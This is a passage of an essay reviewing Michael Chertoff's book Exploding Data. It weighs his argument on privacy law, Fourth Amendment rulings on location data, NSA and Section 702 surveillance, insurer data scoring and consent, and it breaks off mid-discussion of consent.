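# Michael Chertoff's Exploding Data: its case on surveillance, privacy law and cyber security

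## The book and its claim that the law has fallen behind

Michael Chertoff's *Exploding Data* is a book about surveillance, privacy law and computer security, mainly in the United States. Atlantic Monthly Press published it on 10 July 2018, and a paperback followed in May 2019. Chertoff argues that American judges and legislators shaped privacy law when information about a person was scarce and costly to gather. In his view, those conditions are gone, so the law should focus less on who gathers data and more on who may search, analyse and act on it.

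Chertoff used the powers he writes about when he worked in government. He spent more than a decade as a federal prosecutor, and on 11 September 2001 he was running the Criminal Division of the Justice Department. There he helped write the Patriot Act, the October 2001 law that widened the government's surveillance powers. The government later used one provision, Section 215, as the legal basis for collecting the phone records of every customer of companies such as Verizon. According to KRWG, a public radio station, Chertoff said on the radio in July 2018 that he had not changed his mind about it, but had become aware of the risks of data collection as well as its uses. He was a federal appeals judge from 2003 to 2005 and Secretary of Homeland Security from 2005 to 2009. He then co-founded the Chertoff Group, a security consultancy that sells advice on the dangers he describes.

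According to the Greenville Library catalogue, the book opens with an introduction, a chapter on how the internet changed data, and one on how law and policy responded to earlier recording technologies. The next two chapters deal with privacy and security today. Separate chapters then cover companies, conflicts between national laws, and cyber warfare, and the conclusion gives recommendations.

### Three periods, three kinds of protection

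In *Big Nanny Is Watching You*, an excerpt from the book's introduction printed in the magazine *Chief Executive*, Chertoff divides the history of recorded information into three periods and matches a legal protection to each. Data 1.0 covers the period before automatic recording, when people set down what they saw or heard in handwriting, print or drawings. The law then protected physical space through property rights. An official needed a judge's permission to search a house, but not to watch its front door from the street.

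Data 2.0 began in the nineteenth century with photography and the telephone. A wiretap could pick up conversations in a home without anyone entering it, so protecting property no longer reliably protected privacy. The law eventually protected private conversations, even on wires that ran over public land. In the first chapter, *What Is the Internet and How Did It Change Data?*, Chertoff dates the first practical telephone to 1876. The Supreme Court held in 1928 that tapping a line from outside was not a search, and it reversed itself only in 1967.

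Data 3.0 is the present period, in which digital storage is combined with data analytics, software that examines large stores of data and draws conclusions people could not reach unaided. Chertoff finds no settled protection for this period, so he proposes that people have a right to control data about themselves, including data that originated in a public place or that somebody else recorded.

This history is a little too neat. Judges kept relying on property rights after conversation gained its own protection, and they still do in cases about satellites and servers.

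### What counts as a search

Much of the argument depends on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a single sentence that Bomboy (2026) quotes in full in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*. It secures people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. When police look for evidence of a crime, a search usually needs a warrant to be reasonable. A warrant is written permission from a judge or magistrate, who must find probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and must specify what the police may examine. These requirements apply only if the police conduct a "search", so lawyers argue hard over what counts as one.

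For a long time, a search meant a physical intrusion on property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), federal agents had recorded a man's calls from a public telephone booth without entering it, and the Court held that this was a search. The test that grew out of the case requires that the person tried to keep something private and that society accepts the expectation of privacy as reasonable.

Chertoff thinks the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test is circular. In *Every Slightly Atypical Decision*, an interview about the book, he told Fitch that nobody under an authoritarian government can expect much privacy, so under the test nobody there has a right to it. A state could therefore loosen the legal limits on its surveillance by watching people more.

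Judges can keep the privacy baseline from sinking as surveillance spreads by fixing it in the past. In the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the latest ruling on location data, Justice Elena Kagan repeated an older formula that courts should preserve the degree of privacy against government that people had when the country adopted the Fourth Amendment. Judges must still work out what that eighteenth-century standard implies for a smartphone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who would scrap the *Katz* test, complained in the same case that nobody knows whether it depends on what people do expect or what they ought to expect.

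The third-party doctrine matters even more for digital records. Under this rule, a person who hands information to a business or anyone else generally loses constitutional protection for it. The Court applied it to cheques and deposit slips at a bank in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the numbers a telephone customer dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In both cases the justices reasoned that the customer had handed over the information voluntarily. The doctrine left a few kinds of records open to the police in the 1970s, but nearly everything a person does on a phone now passes through a company's computers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in 2012 that the doctrine's premise is "ill suited to the digital age". *The Fourth Amendment in the Information Age* (2016) quotes her remark at its opening.

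### The argument, step by step

Chertoff makes his case partly in the book's introduction and partly in the talks and interviews around it. In order, it goes like this:

1. Facts about a person used to lie scattered among many people and filing cabinets, and assembling them cost more than it was usually worth. Chertoff called this protection "information friction" in an interview for The Cyberlaw Podcast's *Ah, September, when Europe unleashes a summer's worth of crazy*. Connected devices now generate the facts, cheap storage keeps them, and analytics makes them worth keeping.

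2. Scale then changes the substance of what an observer learns. Many small facts in one place add up to an almost continuous view of a life.

3. A rule that asks only whether each fact was public or private therefore fails, because it gives the same answer for one fact as for a million.

4. Privacy in the sense of concealment is lost. In the excerpt Chertoff writes that "hiding or obscuring behavior is impossible" in a world of Data 3.0.

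5. The value left to protect is autonomy, which Chertoff defines as "the ability to make our own personal choices, restricted only by transparent laws". He allows that social norms also influence those choices, through a person's reputation in the community.

Data collection, storage and analysis reinforce one another, as Chertoff explained in *Security and Privacy in an Age of Exploding Data*, a March 2016 University of Chicago Law School talk in which he tried out the book's ideas. Nobody can read petabytes of stored records, so storage alone would have changed little. Once software could sort the records, companies and governments had a reason to collect and store more.

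*United States v. Jones* (2012) shows the first three steps together. Police attached a GPS tracker to a suspected drug dealer's car and followed it for four weeks. On an older view, they needed no warrant. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court had allowed officers to use a radio beeper to help them tail a car, because anyone can see a car on a public road. Every location recorded in *Jones* was public in that sense.

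A single sighting of a car outside a clinic reveals very little. Seeing it there every Tuesday morning reveals a good deal more, and four weeks of such data will also show where the driver sleeps and worships. To compile that record without a tracker, police would have had to tail the car for 672 hours, or 84 eight-hour shifts for a single officer. They would have done this for very few suspects, so the cost limited surveillance much as a law would, until the tracker removed that cost.

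The justices agreed that the police had conducted a search but disagreed about why. Five relied on the physical act of attaching a device to the car, which is Data 1.0 reasoning. An overlapping group of five thought that long-term tracking itself invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. In his University of Chicago Law School talk, Chertoff sensibly relied on the second group's view, since police could pull the same data from a car's own navigation system without attaching anything to the car.

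### Where the argument is weakest

The fourth step is the first with a problem, because Chertoff is inconsistent about whether people can opt out of the data stream. Early in the excerpt he calls opting out "extremely difficult", but later he says hiding is "impossible". On The Cyberlaw Podcast he called it "almost impossible" unless a person went radically off the grid. He told Fitch that careful people can still "mitigate the damage".

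If hiding from data collection is merely hard, law and engineering can make it easier, and limits on collection remain worth having. Those limits are close to pointless if hiding is impossible, which would leave only rules about how data is used. Chertoff's programme relies on the claim that hiding is impossible, but his examples (loyalty cards, shops that refuse cash, fitness trackers) support only the claim that it is hard.

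Google has since provided a counter-example. In July 2025 it moved its users' location diaries off its own servers and onto their devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer police demands for data on everyone near a crime scene. That design decision made this kind of surveillance harder again. Phone carriers and many other apps still log people's movements, but even partial concealment contradicts the claim that concealment is "impossible". Chertoff partly concedes this in the 2016 talk, where he argued against forcing companies to weaken encryption, which is a tool for hiding things.

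The last step also has problems. Chertoff's definition allows community norms to influence a person's choices, yet he lists shaming among the harms. He seems to accept pressure from neighbours and colleagues as part of ordinary life, but not pressure from strangers online who punish someone for their politics. That distinction would be hard to write into a statute. If a watcher reads everything in secret and never acts on it, no choice changes and autonomy seems intact, but most people would still say the watcher had wronged them. Chertoff can reply that people who suspect surveillance begin to police themselves, a point he accepted on The Cyberlaw Podcast, but that reply covers only surveillance that people suspect.

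### Courts adapt the old rules

The Supreme Court was moving in the same direction while Chertoff was working out this argument. Police who arrest someone may normally search whatever that person is carrying, to find weapons and preserve evidence. In *Riley v. California* (2014) the justices refused to extend this rule to mobile phones, because phones hold so much personal information. Discussing the case at the University of Chicago Law School, Chertoff raised a larger question about data stored on distant servers. A phone that unlocks such data may be less like a briefcase than like a house key, and an officer who finds a key in someone's pocket is not entitled to search the house.

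*Carpenter v. United States* followed on 22 June 2018. Police investigating a string of shop robberies had obtained, without a warrant, a suspect's cell-site records, the log a carrier keeps of which masts a phone connects to. The records gave an average of 101 positions a day, each accurate only to an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in force but declined to apply the third-party doctrine to these records, because they reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers do and because nobody "shares" them in the ordinary sense, since the carrier collects them whenever a person carries a working phone.

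That ruling came eighteen days before the book went on sale, so the first edition is very unlikely to discuss it. The case had been before the Court since 2017, so Chertoff could have mentioned it as an open question, but the excerpt does not name it. On The Cyberlaw Podcast in September 2018, he said the book's observation that scale changes substance was "the lesson of Carpenter", but that is not evidence that the book discusses the ruling. His 2016 talk is better evidence of foresight. More than two years before the decision, he had read the opinions in *Jones* and predicted that public data might, at a certain scale, need some of the protection that private data gets.

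Legal writers have described the shift much as Chertoff does. The *George Washington Law Review*'s July 2018 commentary, *Carpenter v. United States*, says the ruling cemented a different approach to big data that began with *Jones*. *A Third-Party Doctrine for Digital Metadata* goes further and argues that *Jones*, *Riley* and *Carpenter* together undermine the older law's division between public and private. That claim is Chertoff's third step. The law professor Orin Kerr treats *Carpenter* more conservatively, as an adjustment of existing rules to new technology. He does so in *The Carpenter Adjustment* (2026), a chapter of his book *The Digital Fourth Amendment* published on The Volokh Conspiracy.

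### Location data after *Chatrie*

*Carpenter* left open whether police could take less than a week of location data without a warrant. The answer came on 29 June 2026, in a case about the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. A man had taken $195,000 in May 2019, and police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which police use to find out who was at a particular place. Google first gave them anonymous data on the 19 users whose phones were within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Officers picked nine of these users and received two hours of their movements, both inside and outside that area. They then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

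Six justices held that obtaining this data was a search, five of them on Kagan's reasoning. Google's records were much finer than those in *Carpenter*, with a reading about every two minutes, or 720 a day, accurate to around twenty metres. The government replied that two hours of data is too little to reveal much about a person's life. The volume of data gave that argument some support, since two hours yields about 60 readings, against some 700 for the week in *Carpenter*. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that the police were choosing their two hours with hindsight from a full record of people's movements. It did not matter that Chatrie had switched the feature on, because Google repeatedly prompts its users to do so, and using an ordinary phone service does not amount to sharing one's movements with the world.

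This changes the argument from scale. The justices in *Jones* and *Carpenter* were troubled by how much data police took, whereas in *Chatrie* police took little and the worry was the size of the database it came from. Gorsuch identified the weakness in this argument when he asked why a digital record of an hour or two should invade privacy if an officer could tail the same man for just as long without a warrant. The best answer is information friction, because the officer has to choose a target in advance, while the database already holds records of everybody's movements. But if a vast database makes even a small extract intrusive, building the database is part of the problem. That is awkward for Chertoff, who would let the government collect data first and restrict searches afterwards.

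Police now generally need a warrant to get a phone's location history from a company, however short the period, except in an emergency. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have found the warrant's later stages defective because officers, rather than a magistrate, chose which phones to pursue. Bank records remain unprotected under *Miller*. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and the majority did not answer.

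These opinions weaken Chertoff's claim that new technology does not fit existing doctrine. The majority used *Katz*, a Data 2.0 test, to protect movements in public, and it kept the word "privacy". Gorsuch reached the same protection through property, the oldest approach. He reasoned that the location history belonged to Chatrie because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it and Google had promised to keep others out. That reasoning comes very close to a right of control. But Chertoff says courts, as well as legislators and administrators, must rebuild the law, so judges who do so are partly following his advice.

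The dates support Chertoff's claim that the law has fallen behind. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Supreme Court ruled ten years after the first warrant, and eleven months after Google had made such searches of its own records unworkable. Justice Alito called the procedure obsolete and noted that the Court had long left legislatures the main responsibility for regulating new investigative methods.

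The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so none of these rulings stops a company from assembling the same record and selling it or using it to set someone's insurance premium. On The Cyberlaw Podcast, Chertoff said he wanted less change in the rules for government than in those for the private sector, because officials already work under fairly strict ones. The book's claim that the law has fallen behind is strongest for companies' use of data, which *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* do not cover.

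## Government surveillance: collect widely, restrict searching

Chertoff would let officials collect data under a loose standard but bar them from searching it until they had specific grounds. He told Fitch that a threat often becomes visible only when several old records are found to fit together, by which time it is usually too late to start collecting.

On The Cyberlaw Podcast, Chertoff compared this with police work. An officer needs less evidence to stop and frisk someone than to carry out a full search, and a conviction requires still more. The comparison makes bulk collection, the gathering of records about everybody, seem more justified than it is. An officer must suspect someone of something before frisking them, whereas a government that collects a whole country's phone records suspects almost none of the people in them.

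### A phone number that surfaces six months late

In an invented case, police abroad arrest a bomb-maker in July and find an American phone number in his notebook. The phone's owner used it in January to arrange an attack and then threw it away. Investigators want to know whom the owner called.

If nobody kept the records, they cannot find out. They can monitor the number from now on, but the phone is in a landfill.

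If the phone companies kept the records, investigators can get a court order for them. Records from six months ago should still exist, because federal rules have long required carriers to keep billing records of toll calls for 18 months. The order might produce 40 numbers. To find out who those people called, investigators may have to go back to several companies, which takes time, and they cannot recover anything a company has deleted.

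If the state has kept the records, an analyst with approval can type in the number and see the January calls within minutes. The analyst can also see the other calls of everyone that number was connected to, whichever phone company carried them.

Chertoff's point about lost evidence is therefore a good argument for keeping records, but a much weaker one for having the government keep them instead of the companies. Holding the records itself gives the state speed, completeness and perhaps a longer archive. But the government then also holds the records of people who aren't suspects, and a later administration may have different ideas about who is suspicious.

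The law professors Barry Friedman and Danielle Citron object to the collection itself in *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, published in the *Virginia Law Review* in October 2024. They want agencies to stop collecting data in bulk about people they have no reason to suspect, at least until elected bodies have openly authorised it, with proof that it works and safeguards against harm. Chertoff's search rule would be one of those safeguards, but it would not meet any of the other conditions.

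### The phone-records programme

The US government has tried both kinds of custody. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the government, collected Americans' call records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. These metadata showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The program matched Chertoff's design almost exactly, since the agency kept the records for five years and its analysts could search for a number only if they had reasonable grounds to link it to a terrorist group.

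The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Congress ended the bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. The records then stayed with the companies, and the government needed a judge's approval to obtain those connected to a particular suspect number.

In an NPR interview, reproduced in Maine Public's *Michael Chertoff On Privacy In The Digital Age*, Chertoff cited this change as proof that the government adjusts when people worry. The host, Noel King, replied that the public knew about the programme only because of Snowden, and asked whether Chertoff trusted the government to police itself. He said he did, because Congress had known about the collection, the courts had approved it, and it was under regular review. When King objected that nothing had changed until the leaks, Chertoff conceded that "somewhat greater transparency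 would be a good thing". He thought most people would have accepted the programme if the government had disclosed its scope and released the court opinions sooner.

King made the stronger argument in this exchange. People cannot object to a programme they have never heard of, so the government could respond to objections only after a leak. Chertoff also argued on The Cyberlaw Podcast that a democratic government has to act visibly if it is to do worse things to people than companies do, but the phone-records programme ran in secret for seven years.

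Court findings also weaken his claim that the programme complied with the law. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised collection on this scale. The regular reviews had also uncovered a serious problem, but only after almost three years. In early 2009 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and supervises this kind of spying, learned that the NSA had been checking new call records against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed the suspicion test. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that March that this central safeguard had never functioned effectively.

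### Did the records help?

Adam Chilton, the law professor who responded to Chertoff's 2016 talk at the University of Chicago Law School, explained why outsiders struggle to judge such programmes. The government keeps the details secret. Nearly everyone uses the phones and services concerned, so researchers have no comparison group. Terrorist attacks are also so rare that when officials say they prevented some, nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise. Chilton thought this left people arguing from the ideology they already held.

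Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, had security clearances, so they could see classified information. They reviewed each case the government cited as a success. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect only once in seven years. He had sent money to a Somali militant group but was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

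The replacement did little better. In February 2020 the board reported that the version created by the USA Freedom Act had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one led to a new investigation. By then the NSA had shut the programme down, after deleting years of records because phone companies had sent it data it had no right to receive.

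Chertoff could answer that surveillance is like fire insurance, which is worth buying even if the house never burns. The comparison has some merit, but an insurer knows roughly how often houses burn and what the policy costs. Nobody has produced comparable figures for bulk phone records, so the board's case-by-case review is the best evidence available. That review counts against the government keeping the records, and the later results suggest that moving them to the companies lost very little.

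### Following links and searching for patterns

Speaking at the University of Chicago, Chertoff defended mass collection by saying that "you can't search for the needle if you don't have the haystack". This image conflates two kinds of search. Investigators can start from a known suspect and follow the links outwards, as in the July example, or they can start with no suspect and have software look through everyone's records for behaviour that resembles a plot.

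Link-following is the easier task to defend, but the number of people it covers grows quickly. NSA analysts could originally go three steps from a suspect phone number. If each person has 75 contacts and none of them overlap, the first step reaches 75 people, the second 5,625 and the third 421,875. President Obama cut the limit to two steps in 2014.

Pattern-searching has a statistical problem that better software only partly solves. The figures below are invented. Suppose a program correctly flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, which is far better than anyone should expect. The table shows the results when investigators run it on a whole country, and then only on the contacts of one known plotter.

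| | Whole country | One plotter's contacts |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 200,000,000 | 100 |
| Real plotters among them | 1,000 | 2 |
| Plotters flagged | 990 | about 2 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 200,000 | about 0.1 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a plotter | about 1 in 200 | about 19 in 20 |

The software is equally accurate in both columns. The national search fails because innocent people outnumber plotters by 200,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real hits. If an agent needed one working day to clear each false alarm, clearing them all would take about 800 agents a year. The second column probably understates false alarms somewhat, since a plotter's friends and relatives are likely to resemble the plotter more than strangers do.

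Link-following needs old records, but phone companies can usually supply them. Pattern-searching across a population does need everyone's records in one place, and it is also the method most likely to waste investigators' time on innocent people.

### Searching for Americans under Section 702

Chertoff's proposal also depends on officials obeying the search rules. The best evidence on that comes from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008. Under it, agencies have collected the calls and emails of foreigners abroad from American companies. The surveillance court approved the general procedures once a year instead of issuing an order for each target. Agencies choose individual targets, so this is not bulk collection like the phone-records programme. But there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's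 *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), and the collected calls and emails include some with Americans.

Those Americans' messages end up in the databases. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the targets, but it can search that data by an American's name, phone number or email address. The person searching must have specific facts that give reason to expect foreign intelligence. In 2024 Congress wrote several of the FBI's internal controls into law, including approval by a supervisor or lawyer, and largely banned searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crimes.

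The FBI's early record was poor. A Wikipedia-derived page, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, mentions more than 70,000 improper searches in March 2017 connected with security reviews of people who needed access to FBI buildings. A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 described about 278,000 improper searches from before the FBI tightened its procedures. One batch covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

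The annual totals have since fallen greatly, though the FBI changed its counting method during that time. The table combines official figures with those in Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for a warrant requirement.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | every search |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | every search |
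| 2022 | 119,383 | each search term once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | each search term once |
| 2025 | 7,413 | each search term once |

Part of the first drop came from a software change. FBI staff had been searching Section 702 data by default unless they opted out, and after the change they had to opt in. The new default may have prevented more careless searches than training could have. An official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), puts compliance with the search rules at 98.9%. If that rate applied to all 7,413 search terms in 2025, about 80 would have broken the rules.

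These figures leave out an unknown number of searches. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned that the FBI had a filtering tool that listed people in contact with a foreign target and let agents pull up those people's messages. The FBI had not treated this as searching. According to Just Security, it therefore did not count these searches, and its agents probably also skipped the required approvals and written reasons. The department could not check old searches because it lacked the data. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025, but in March 2026 the surveillance court again objected to agencies' tools for processing messages, according to a *New York Times* report cited by The American Prospect (2026).

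This is a serious problem for Chertoff. A rule about searching protects people only if someone outside the agency decides what counts as a search, and the FBI used a definition that exempted its own tool for months or years. A collection limit is easier to check, since an agency cannot misuse data it never had. Still, the recorded numbers suggest that rules backed by logs, approvals and audits can change behaviour a great deal. They may even change it too much. Just Security cites a 2025 inspector general's report in which FBI employees worried that "audit fatigue" was discouraging colleagues from making legitimate searches.

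### Should searching need a warrant?

Privacy groups want a judge, rather than the FBI, to approve access to Americans' messages. A 2024 attempt to require this failed in the House by one vote. This requirement would also restrict how data is used, so Chertoff and many of his critics disagree about how strict the search rule under Section 702 should be.

Chertoff's position is closer to the warrant proposals than it looks. He said on The Cyberlaw Podcast that he would set a fairly low threshold for finding out whether an American had been in contact with a known terrorist, because the fact of a contact is a kind of metadata. Most of the warrant proposals also let the FBI check for contact first. Just Security estimates that this check would remove between 62% and 98% of the warrant applications. They differ over the content of the messages. Chertoff suggested following the practice in criminal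 wiretaps, where officers with a warrant for the original interception can look at what they recorded and then set aside whatever is irrelevant. But Section 702 involves no warrant for the original interception, which weakens the comparison.

The courts considered this question in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident of the United States. The FBI arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists before the government revealed that some of its evidence derived from Section 702. Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) reports that in 2019 a federal appeals court held that the government had lawfully collected his emails with foreign targets, but that searching the stored data for him was a separate event under the Fourth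 Amendment and had to be reasonable in its own right. In early 2025 the trial court ruled that the searches had required a warrant. The government had searched over many months and could not explain why seeking a judge's approval would have hindered it.

The trial court still allowed the evidence against Hasbajrami because the agents had followed the procedures in force in 2011. In 2024, the surveillance court had reached the opposite conclusion about warrants. The appeals court heard the case again on 28 April 2026, as the ACLU (2026) announced, and had published no decision by early December.

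Both courts in the *Hasbajrami* litigation treated collecting and searching as separate acts that need separate justification, which is the core of Chertoff's position. The trial court took the idea of a stricter test for searching more seriously than he did in the interview.

European judges have also treated the stages of surveillance separately, but they put controls on all of them. In September 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on bulk interception by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but found Britain's oversight of the selection process too weak and its protection of metadata inadequate. Chertoff agreed on The Cyberlaw Podcast that the ruling resembled his own view.

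In May 2021 the court's Grand Chamber, its highest level, again accepted bulk interception in principle. Much like Chertoff, it reasoned that the intrusion grows as officials move from gathering messages to examining them. But it required safeguards throughout the process, including approval by a body independent of the government before interception starts. Britain had broken the European Convention on Human Rights partly because a government minister had approved the warrants. Relaxing the standard for collection and leaving the serious checks until later would not satisfy that judgment.

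### Powers with an end date

Chertoff also suggested to Fitch that the country agree in advance on a limited period after a major attack when the government could watch more widely, at least for certain kinds of data. Legislators would then settle the limits calmly. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, so he had good reason to worry about hastily written laws.

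However, end dates do not reliably end surveillance. Section 215's expanded powers were due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing them until 2020. Section 702 did expire on 12 June 2026, yet surveillance under it continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court authorisations remain valid until their own expiry dates. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours a warrant requirement, says the latest one lasts until March 2027. An emergency law on Chertoff's model would have to specify when collection stops and when officials must delete what they gathered. He did not address deletion in his answer to Fitch.

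The government wants Section 702 reinstated. Michigan Public (2026) reported its claim that over 60% of the president's daily briefing depends on Section 702 material. That is a much stronger sign of usefulness than anything officials produced for the phone records, though it measures how often analysts use the material, not how many attacks they prevent. It is also weak evidence for the value of searches for Americans, which are a small part of the programme.

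Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described an effort to revive the law through the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. The question was still open on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Six days earlier, more than 25 civil society groups had written to Congress to oppose that route. They asked Congress to require a court order before officials search for Americans' private messages, and to stop the government from buying personal data from brokers. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target once the current authorisation runs out. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

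## Companies, algorithms and the right to control data

Chertoff worries more about companies than about the government, because companies collect far more data and rarely need anyone's approval to analyse it. The book's concluding chapter calls for laws to "control the use private parties can make of individual data" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2018). In his talks and interviews, he set out what those laws should require.

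### How records turn into pressure

The book's introduction includes a story set in 2084. A monitor wakes a man called James at 5:43 every morning, offers him three approved breakfasts and questions him if he refuses them all. A chip implanted at birth lets anyone find him. A colleague stops glancing at him when the monitor flags her glances as a waste of company resources, and he eventually gives up on her. By the end, Chertoff writes, "James wonders about just what is, no longer about what might be."

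Parents bought the first chips as an expensive protection against kidnapping, and homeowners installed scanners once criminals began to target houses without them. No dictator planned the system. Chertoff calls the result "Big Nanny", surveillance that people welcome because it seems to protect them.

Chertoff's main present-day example is the car insurer that offers a discount to drivers who let a device record how sharply they brake and accelerate. In a September 2018 talk at the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, he imagined the insurer combining this with other records, such as a glass of wine ordered at a restaurant just before the drive. Software turns the combined data into an estimate of risk, which the insurer uses to set the premium. On The Cyberlaw Podcast he pointed out that "one man's discount is another man's penalty". Drivers who know this will choose their route,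 their speed and perhaps what they eat and drink with that estimate in mind.

He then extends the example to health insurance, with premiums that depend on fitness tracker data, groceries and sleep. Part of this is already illegal in the United States, where since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has let insurers who sell to individuals and small businesses vary premiums only by age, location, family size and tobacco use. But employers can still reward staff for meeting health targets, and life insurers can use fitness data.

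Chertoff gave Fitch two objections to this kind of scoring. The first is that the software has no information about why someone bought a dessert, which may have been for a friend's birthday party. The second is that people who have to explain "every slightly atypical decision" are no longer choosing freely. An insurer could fix the first problem by finding out about the party, but that would make the second one worse.

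His principle fits health better than driving. In London he said that freedom includes unwise choices "as long as they only affect you", and the event's chair, Alan Mendoza, replied that a drunk driver can kill someone else. Chertoff answered that drink-driving is already a crime and that monitoring might help in one or two areas. Monitoring seems to help quite a lot on the road. In 2021 the economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman used data from a large American car insurer to show that drivers became about 30% safer while the insurer monitored them. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar argues that heavy-handed privacy laws already cause deaths by blocking uses of data that would prevent accidents and improve medical treatment.

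Chertoff accepts the medical part of that argument. He told Fitch that combining data with artificial intelligence (AI) would let doctors find patterns across a large population and tailor treatment to each patient. The insurer's score relies on the same pooling and inference, so he wants to regulate what people do with the results.

The excerpt mentions AI only briefly, under "Data 4.0", a possible next period in which people have software embedded in their bodies. It gives insulin pumps, pacemakers and computer-driven limbs as examples of the first steps. Chertoff treats the software that scores people as data analytics, which he places under Data 3.0.

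In the excerpt and interviews, Chertoff says little about how often scores are wrong, whether some groups are scored more harshly, or how anyone could contest a score. Yet scoring a whole population will produce many wrong scores, much as a pattern search for terrorists produces false alarms. Chertoff also overstated the lack of protection when he said on The Cyberlaw Podcast that a job applicant rejected over eating and sleeping habits would never find out why. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, employers and insurers who act against someone because of a consumer reporting agency's report must tell that person, who can dispute errors in the report. The act generally doesn't cover data that an insurer gathers through its own device.

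### China's social credit system

Chertoff uses China to show where scoring could lead. He told Fitch that the country had set up a system that scores people on what they buy, what they search for and who their friends are, and gives those with high scores better treatment. When someone in the London audience asked for details, he said he didn't know whether it was "fully deployed". In PBS's *Michael Chertoff on the Growing Threats to Our Privacy Today* (2019), he described it as something the Chinese were still working on.

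The more cautious version was closer to the truth. Researchers such as Jeremy Daum of Yale and Vincent Brussee, formerly of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, have found no national score for individuals. Social credit in China is mostly a collection of government records and blacklists, many of them about whether businesses obey regulations. The best-known blacklist names people who have failed to obey court judgments, usually by not paying a debt. By the end of 2018, the authorities had used it to block 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. Some cities did give residents points for good behaviour, and the technology company Ant ran a voluntary commercial score, but neither was the comprehensive national monitoring system that Chertoff described.

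Surveillance in Xinjiang comes much closer to Chertoff's description. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police there used a system that combined data on people's movements, phones and even electricity use, and picked out individuals for investigation, some of whom ended up in detention. Police used it mainly on Uyghurs and other Muslims. Because the system didn't rely on incentives such as shopping discounts, it is better evidence for his fear of government control than for his claim that private incentives could produce the same result.

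### A three-part rule for companies

On The Cyberlaw Podcast, Chertoff sorted companies' uses of data into three groups. He had tried out an early version of this grouping at the University of Chicago Law School in 2016. The table shows how the groups apply to a map app.

| Use of data | Map app example | What Chertoff would require |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic: the service needs it to work | The app uses your location to give directions | No further consent |
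| Any other purpose | The company uses your location to show you ads for nearby shops | Your affirmative permission |
| Data from other people, combined into a profile of you | The company adds photos your friends took of you at a restaurant | The strongest right of control |

Chertoff told Coverage Opinions, an insurance-law newsletter, about someone who emailed a lawyer about a divorce and then began seeing ads for a dating site. The email provider had automatically scanned the messages. Delivering an email is an intrinsic use, but mining it for advertising is not, even if the provider never shares the message.

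The line between uses of data that are intrinsic to a service and those that aren't is not always clear. A map app estimates traffic from the movements of everyone who uses it, which is arguably part of the service. A company that describes its service as "a personalised experience" could call almost any use of data intrinsic, so someone outside the company would have to decide what the service needs. The FBI's filtering tool raised the same problem, because the agency had decided for itself what counted as a search.

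Data about a person that comes from other people is even harder to control. In the 2016 version, a company that had built a profile from such data would have to tell the person and delete the data if they refused consent. But to ask permission from a stranger in a photograph, the company must first identify the stranger. A better rule would stop the company from building the profile unless the person had already agreed, which would be close to a rule on collecting data.

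### When consent stops being a choice

In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Chertoff warns that people often give up their data for a little convenience or a lower price without seeing how it may harm them later. He doesn't think clicking "I agree" is sufficient consent. In one of the book's invented scenarios, as summarised by Fitch, parents quickly click through a consent form for a talking doll called Talkie Terry, which then sends data about the whole family to its manufacturer and countless others.

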